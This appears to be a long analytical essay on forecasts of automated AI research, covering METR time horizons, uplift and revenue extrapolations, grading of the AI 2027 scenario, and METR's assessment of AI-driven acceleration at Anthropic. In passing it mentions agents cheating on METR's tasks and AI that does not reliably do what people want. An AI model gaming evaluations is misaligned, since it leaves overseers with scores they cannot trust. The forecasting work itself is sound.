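Some commenters on the LessWrong post thought the 80% horizons already showed a slowdown. They saw fast growth up to OpenAI's o3 and then a return to the older trend, with Opus 4.6 close to it even though its 50% horizon had jumped. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon exactly on trend or slightly below it.

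Much of this gap may come from the fitting method. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Better results on the hardest tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa explains in METR's note on limitations. In Barry's test, removing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes raised its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours. With the lower 50% horizon of 9 hours, this brings the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon back to about four, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

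The failures on easy tasks were real, however. In most programming, they may be a nuisance that a second attempt fixes. But in a training run, an agent that can debug a complicated system for hours and occasionally mishandles a ten-minute job could do a lot of damage.

Todd suggested watching whether Mythos reached an 80% horizon of 6 hours, which would be about six months of progress in two months. The news aggregator PulseAugur reports about 3 hours. That is half Todd's threshold but more than twice Opus 4.6's figure, so it doesn't support a return to the older slope either.

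Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's strong results on agent tasks. The results could be a fluke, or they could come from an unusually large increase in training compute, from models learning general skills for long tasks, or from AI speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.

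### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Agents were meanwhile completing some projects far longer than anything in METR's suite. Claude, for example, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, almost entirely on its own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that on 1 March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, whereas Greenblatt had expected about four times.

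Greenblatt attributes this to an agent's ability to write tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. A bad decision does little harm, because a test fails and the agent tries something else. Companies can also use such checks during training, but Greenblatt thinks the larger benefit comes from the agent checking its own work as it goes. Because agents can recover from their mistakes so easily on these tasks, Greenblatt thinks growth on them is already superexponential.

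To test this, Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. They did much worse at improving a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised, making between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing among them, and they wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

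METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar contrast, though with shorter projects, in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from March to June. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at problems that required strategic judgement.

Even in software, passing tests is a lower standard than doing the job well. According to a study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

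Cotra emphasises a different reason: agents might succeed on huge projects because such projects can be split up. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but they can usually work on different pieces of a months-long project at the same time. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a project of almost any size among the others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

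Both explanations imply that a frontier training run is an unusually hard case. Greenblatt says that optimising many parts of a full-scale run is not easy to check, because finding out whether a change is correct and efficient takes expensive experiments. The work of running it is also hard to divide into separate tasks, since a decision about an odd loss curve depends on everything that has happened in the run so far. Much of the preparation suits agents better. They could build internal tools, or write a fast version of a precisely specified model design and compare it with a slow, trusted version at small scale. Greenblatt is unsure whether preparing data counts as easy to check.

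Greenblatt thought that, at the current rate of progress, AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best experts, which requires research taste. But agents with mediocre taste could still speed up AI progress a lot by engineering quickly while people supply the ideas, because much of that progress comes from fairly ordinary research. Coding would then be close to fully automated, though frontier training would still need people.

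### How the forecasts moved

In its first-quarter update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both forecasters adopted the new METR data and faster doubling times, 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A lower threshold is a judgement about how capable AI must be before a company can do without human coders, and METR's measurements can't confirm it. Revising that judgement after seeing what a model can do in practice is reasonable, but it means Opus 4.6 affects the forecast twice, by raising the trend and by lowering the threshold.

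Even with the new inputs, simple extrapolation reaches a year of work in autumn 2029. That is almost 11 doublings from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median of mid 2028 is more than a year earlier because his model also allows for superexponential growth and for AI speeding up research. If the trend's recent pace turned out to be temporary, his date would move later by much more than the one-month date.

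The AI Futures Project gave some weight to evidence from outside METR's suite. Coding agents had become far more useful and popular, and some AI company researchers it respected expected automated research even sooner than it did. It treated their confidence as modest evidence because, if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, it would have had good reason to doubt that date.

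Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. This forecast is the most relevant to autonomous frontier training, and it is based on Greenblatt's own experiments and METR's trend. Greenblatt also gave a median estimate of early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers and engineers than go back to the AI of 2020.

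Cotra's forecast became outdated even faster. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. A month later, Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than 8 hours, and Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. Cotra still gave only a 10% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2026, because that would require a surprising amount of progress in research judgement and creativity.

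## Extrapolating speed-up, revenue and scenario pace, August 2026

Longer tasks would let METR measure the best models again, but they wouldn't show how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had given estimates ranging from one to 125 years of work, and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project weren't sure that the milestone corresponds to any finite horizon.

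In their August update, they therefore added two other measures, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and the leading company's revenue. Either can replace the time horizon in the AI Futures Model. The group also derived a date without the model by checking how closely real events were keeping up with the AI 2027 scenario.

### Extrapolating uplift

An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the method extrapolates only the part above 1. It assumes that this part doubles at a constant pace:

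time to milestone = doubling time × log2((uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the milestone:

5 months × log2(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.2 ≈ 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest an uplift of 4x and, after a correction, a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives a much earlier date:

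3.5 months × log2(19 ÷ 3) = 3.5 × 2.7 ≈ 9 months

The table applies the formula to other inputs, counting from mid-August 2026 and keeping the milestone at 20x.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.75x | 5 months | 4.7 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |
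| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |

The threshold matters much less here than for time horizons, since halving or doubling the 20x figure moves Kokotajlo's date by only about five months. But the figure is still estimated, not measured. The AI Futures Model gives 32x in its median case, based on assumptions about how human and AI labour combine, and the forecasters lowered this because AIs can also complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do.

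In the full model, growth in uplift speeds up as the milestone approaches. The model's S-curve for the share of coding tasks automated has a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggested that growth might slow instead, because AIs that reason poorly about evidence or don't reliably do what people want could hold back coding even as their technical skill improves. Past uplift figures already reflect some of this effect, but it could matter more as people check less of the work.

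A large speed-up doesn't mean that AI can run training on its own. Even if engineers work 20 times as fast because AI does nearly everything, they might still have to decide whether to restart a failing run.

### Trials of present uplift

The method replaces an uncertain threshold with a starting point that is also uncertain, because nobody has measured uplift at AI companies well. The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed developers down. METR followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor.

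The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In the uplift method's terms, they believed their uplift was 1.25x when it was about 0.84x.

METR's result does not apply to every setting. In a 2024 trial at Google, AI cut the time 96 engineers spent on a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). METR's developers had less to gain from AI because they knew their own code very well. People who run frontier training also know their systems well, but the agents they use in 2026 are far better than the tools in either trial.

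METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x.

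METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

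*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and people mattered. Under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, it found a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the data as a whole. Selection could therefore matter a lot, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between 6% and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, much of which would have to come from newer models.

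Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound on today's uplift. The figure comes from late-2025 AI and a study that was probably biased downwards, so an uplift that low today is very unlikely. It is not a statistical lower bound, though, because the interval for the new developers includes a slowdown.

METR has since tried a design in which no one has to work without AI. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that gave everyone the same task of speeding up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

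That is a large gain between two models, and the task is closer to frontier training than most of what open-source developers do. However, the pilot didn't measure the uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.2 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast, but nobody measured the speed-up from Opus 4.6. The task also suits agents unusually well because a script's running time is easy to check.

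### Anthropic's staff surveys

The 4x figure is a geometric mean from Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its employees, some of whom were using Claude Mythos Preview. Seven months earlier, the reported uplift was 1.25x. The part above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

Mythos Preview scored well above the long-term trend on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date when a model on that trend would have reached the same score. This lengthened the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time further, to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

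The growth rate may be more reliable than the level, but only if staff exaggerate by a constant factor. If they always report three times the true benefit, the doubling time is unaffected. Kokotajlo's 2x implies a third of the benefit that staff reported in April. If staff exaggerated only in April, and the earlier 1.25x was accurate, the benefit doubled twice, not 3.6 times, and the corrected doubling time would be about six months.

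The earlier figure is also an unreliable starting point. Developers in METR's study reported the same 1.25x when AI was slowing them down. If Anthropic's staff were making a similar mistake in 2025, the true benefit was zero or negative, and no meaningful doubling time can be calculated from it. A small positive benefit is hard to distinguish from zero, and whether it was 0.05 or 0.2 changes the result by two doublings.

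An Anthropic survey about Claude Opus 4.5 found a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among its heaviest users, according to a LessWrong thread started by wunan. A commenter there didn't believe the figures, given how wrong METR's developers had been. From that median, the benefit tripled in about five months, a doubling time of about three months. This comparison is loose because heavy users probably report more uplift than their colleagues.

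Little is public about how Anthropic ran these surveys. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic privately gave METR the survey questions and details of how it followed up with participants, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

#### What 4x would mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought the fourfold figure very unlikely to be true in the sense that matters most. It would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its current AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt's rough guess was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x.

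Staff may have been answering a different question. An engineer might have an agent build ten small tools that would have taken weeks by hand. Without AI, the same work would take many times longer, but the engineer would never have built most of those tools, so the company would lose much less than that suggests. Extra speed is also worth more than extra staff, since ten people can't finish a sequence of dependent steps ten times as fast as one. METR likewise separates uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and finds that these can differ a lot when people change what they work on.

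In May 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about changes in the value of their work as well as its speed. Their median estimates of the change in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR calls such surveys flawed, because people have trouble answering complex questions about quantities, but still useful.

Greenblatt also worked out how much a true fourfold speed-up of staff would speed up AI progress. In this estimate, experiments and labour both limit research:

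research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experimental compute)^0.45

With the same compute, a 4x labour speed-up would make research about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). If algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3x, or about 8x in the AI Futures Model. Anthropic had written that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x.

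Greenblatt would have found a confirmed 4x speed-up alarming. It would have cut Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3, mostly because it would mean that AI was already much closer to that milestone than Greenblatt had thought. Better measurement of the speed-up could therefore settle much of the disagreement about dates.

Anthropic reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, a measure that doesn't rely on people's own estimates of their speed-up. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers an uplift above 2x. That conclusion depends on how valuable the extra code is, and people may be writing code that wasn't worth writing before.

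Two is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026. The trials are too low because of selection and older models, the staff surveys are probably too high, and Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates are both close to 2x. Using Greenblatt's 1.75x instead would delay the date by only two months. The doubling time is the weaker input, because it relies almost entirely on one company's surveys. (Staff there later reported an uplift of about 12x.)

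### Extrapolating revenue

The revenue method is a way around both unmeasured uplift and saturated tests. If customers pay for what AI can do, the leading company's income should rise with its models' ability. The August update related annualised revenue, the latest rate of income multiplied up to a full year, to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = present revenue × 10^((future ECI − present ECI) ÷ 15)

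The forecasters estimated that the index was at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue depends on ability rather than directly on the date, so a slowdown in building data centres or a speed-up from AI research also changes the forecast.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year into the range of $10 billion. That rate can't last long, since three more years of it would take revenue to $10 trillion. The forecasters instead assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year, at which revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold.

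Revenue depends on many things besides AI ability. Companies can earn more by giving a larger share of their chips to customers, or by raising the margin on each answer they sell. The August update left both out of the fitted curve and allowed for them by judgement. If a company moved chips from customers to experiments, it would earn less while its research sped up, so this method would forecast a later milestone even though the milestone was getting closer.

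Competition can also shift sales from one company to another without any change in what AI can do. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. That is a large gap for one company, but it is weak evidence that its models had fallen short.

The revenue threshold is the hardest part to justify, because a company could earn enormous sums from assistants that still need engineers to supervise them, or build an Automated Coder and use it internally before selling it. Customers don't pay for the ability to keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. Revenue is a useful check on whether businesses find the models as helpful as the tests suggest, but it is weak evidence about when AI could run frontier training.

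### The pace of AI 2027

The third approach treats the AI 2027 scenario as a timetable and measures how far the world is behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
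| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the April 2025 model | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |

The grade for time horizons depends heavily on whether the prediction is taken to be the published graph, which contained the drawing error that Lifland later found, or a typical run of the model, which was slower. Uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run.

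Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress, averaged by category, was between 58% and 66% as fast as predicted, which they summarised as roughly 65%. They considered the mean of the individual predictions (75%) and the median (84%) a worse guide. A preliminary revision in July raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. In August they also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses, so some of the increase may come from the change in what they graded.

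To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's timetable by it. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and had coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months later:

21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, so December 2027

21 months ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, so August 2027

A range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March to October 2027. These dates do not account for the slower growth in compute and staff that the forecasters expect. In February, accounting for this slowdown moved the 65% date from late 2027 to mid 2028.

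A pace shows how fast the graded measures have moved, not whether the scenario was right about how far they had to go. If AI 2027 set the milestone at too low a level of ability, the Automated Coder could be late even if every 2025 prediction came true on time. The scenario also has AI speeding up research by increasing amounts, and dividing its timetable by 0.75 assumes that this will still happen, but somewhat later. Uplift, the measure most relevant to that assumption, was among the furthest behind.

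Kokotajlo and colleagues built the scenario around their most likely year rather than their later medians, so they should have expected a pace below 1. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario's is therefore weak evidence against their original forecasts.

### Whether the agreement counts

The forecasters combined the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods using their own weights, then adjusted the results by judgement. This gave the following forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

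| Chance that it has arrived | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date with his inputs, which he said he had guessed without working out what they would imply. This agreement made him slightly more confident, and he moved his median a month earlier because of the pace of AI 2027.

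The agreement has some value because METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts can each mislead for different reasons. For example, cheating on METR's tasks doesn't raise a company's revenue, and staff who overrate their own speed don't change its models' test scores. If the three methods had given dates ten years apart, at least one of them would have been badly wrong.

But they are much less independent than three separate forecasts would be. The same people chose the thresholds and growth rates, already knowing roughly when they expected the milestone. Lifland and colleagues admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. Someone who expects coding to be automated soon will tend to pick a shorter horizon, a faster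 doubling time and a lower revenue threshold, without meaning to make them match.

The 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians supports this, since they used the same three methods and much the same evidence. Some of the gap comes from Lifland's final adjustment for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. The rest comes from differences in judgement that adding more methods didn't remove. A better test would have one group choose the growth rates and another choose the thresholds, with neither seeing the resulting dates until both had finished.

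All three methods also rely on the AI Futures Model for the effect of AI on research, so they could agree even if that part were wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from new METR estimates that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%.

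## Evidence from inside Anthropic and the move to 2027, autumn 2026

Until autumn 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from staff surveys, small trials and public test scores. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying its internal data. On November 5 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

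### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team started on August 12 and finished on October 29, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

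The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
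| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A harder problem is that an index of ability has no natural unit. Whether ten points gained in 2026 are a bigger improvement than ten points gained in 2024 depends on what the analyst assumes about the difficulty of the test tasks. Changing that assumption gives an acceleration factor anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

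METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results might be understated, or the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more believable. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the internal models don't fit that explanation and notes that recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

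METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

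METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. The doubled pace therefore came mostly from people working with AI, and researchers may still have to run the training even when AI greatly speeds up their work.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

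If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated the required speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress:

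speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ (algorithms' share of earlier progress)

If algorithms supplied two thirds of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If they supplied half, they must improve 3 times as fast. These figures match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, later widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

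The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power used for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally and combine like this:

speed of research = √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

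The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Because the human workforce was growing no faster than before, AI had to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that the necessary uplift had reached about 10x after several months, but called the figure very uncertain.

The first two steps are sensitive to METR's estimate, as the table shows. It leaves out the third step, which would raise every figure.

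| Overall pace due to AI | Labour uplift if algorithms supplied two thirds of progress | If they supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 1.7 times | 4.2x | 5.8x |
| 2 times | 6.3x | 9x |
| 3 times | 16x | 25x |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of either 1.3 or 3, which imply very different situations. An uplift of 2x would put Anthropic's engineers about where Kokotajlo placed them in August, while 25x would put them past his estimate of the coding uplift at the Automated Coder milestone.

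Cotra noted that 10x is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, it had criticised Anthropic's earlier survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions (METR, 2026).

The polls may still be roughly consistent with METR's estimate after a large discount. In August, Kokotajlo counted only about a third of the benefit that staff had reported in April. Applying the same discount to 12x gives about 4.7x. That would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast by Cotra's first two steps, with algorithms supplying two thirds of progress. But Cotra's third step would lower this figure, and nobody knows whether staff exaggerated by the same factor in October.

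### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic had also published a more direct measure of automation. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Claude "led" a task if people only supervised it and gave high-level direction (Waldvogel, 2026, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building its own successor*). Anthropic said that Claude never worked fully autonomously.

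Two points don't determine a curve, so the following dates come from fitting a straight line and two S-curves to the February and August shares.

| Curve | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, from 1% in February | February 2027 | Early 2028 |
| S-curve, from 1% in February | October 2026 | End of May 2027 |
| S-curve, from 0.5% in February | Around the start of October 2026 | April 2027 |

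The projected date for reaching 99% varies by about eight months depending on the shape of the curve. With an S-curve, it also depends on whether the February figure was 1% or 0.5%, a difference that ratings by an AI model can hardly measure. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation falls between these dates. He expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thought almost full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

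Even if the forecast were right, a share of 99% would not amount to autonomous frontier training, because by Anthropic's definition people would still supervise the work and set its direction. That direction could include deciding to change the data mix or stop a failing run. The share also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how important that work is. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the trend could eventually, though not inevitably, lead to a system that designs its own successor.

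#### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

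In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but that the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

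In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's public figures don't settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold on observed progress. METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, a harder standard. METR also warned that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic's announcement shows that its leaders expect AI to keep speeding up research, but adds little to the measurements.

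### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published their update on the same day as the amended filing. In August, the AI Futures Project had written that its forecasts hadn't changed much, and Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all the forecasters who contributed thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else.

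They started by working out how much of the acceleration came from AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

which matches the figure they used. They then tried six methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
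| Extending the research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation shares | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, then calculates when AI's taste reaches the level of the best researchers. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Because the method doesn't depend on further acceleration, it perhaps gives the best idea of what METR's finding alone implies. It still relies on the Project's guesses about how good AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves.

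Each additional point on the ECI has recently brought a larger increase in research uplift than the one before, and the method based on index points extends this trend in a straight line. If staff reports are accurate, the method gives a date of December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier, all the speed-up must have come since then, and the date moves to July 2027.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating. That assumption is the main point in dispute about what happens after full automation. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to come before superintelligence, so Lifland and colleagues put it sometime in 2027.

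Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028, because it assumes exponential growth and leaves out any extra acceleration from automation. Lifland and colleagues thought that growth might be faster than exponential, but that staff might also be exaggerating the uplift. Between April and October, the reported uplift rose from 4x to 12x, so the part above 1 doubled about every three months. At that rate it would be in the hundreds by mid-2028, which implies a very high threshold, far beyond anything a person could judge from experience.

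#### Filtering the model's runs

To get the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues left the AI Futures Model unchanged but kept only the simulated runs in which AI's speed-up of overall progress in November 2026 matched 1.7. They then looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in those runs.

Most of the remaining runs have unusually capable AI. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. It then only has to improve from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's, and it is speeding up that progress itself, so this method gives an earlier date than the taste extrapolation.

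The forecasters also tried keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which gave a later date. Runs selected only for reaching 1.7 in November tended to be growing faster by then than a rise from 1.2 in May would imply, so the extra condition favoured slower-growing runs.

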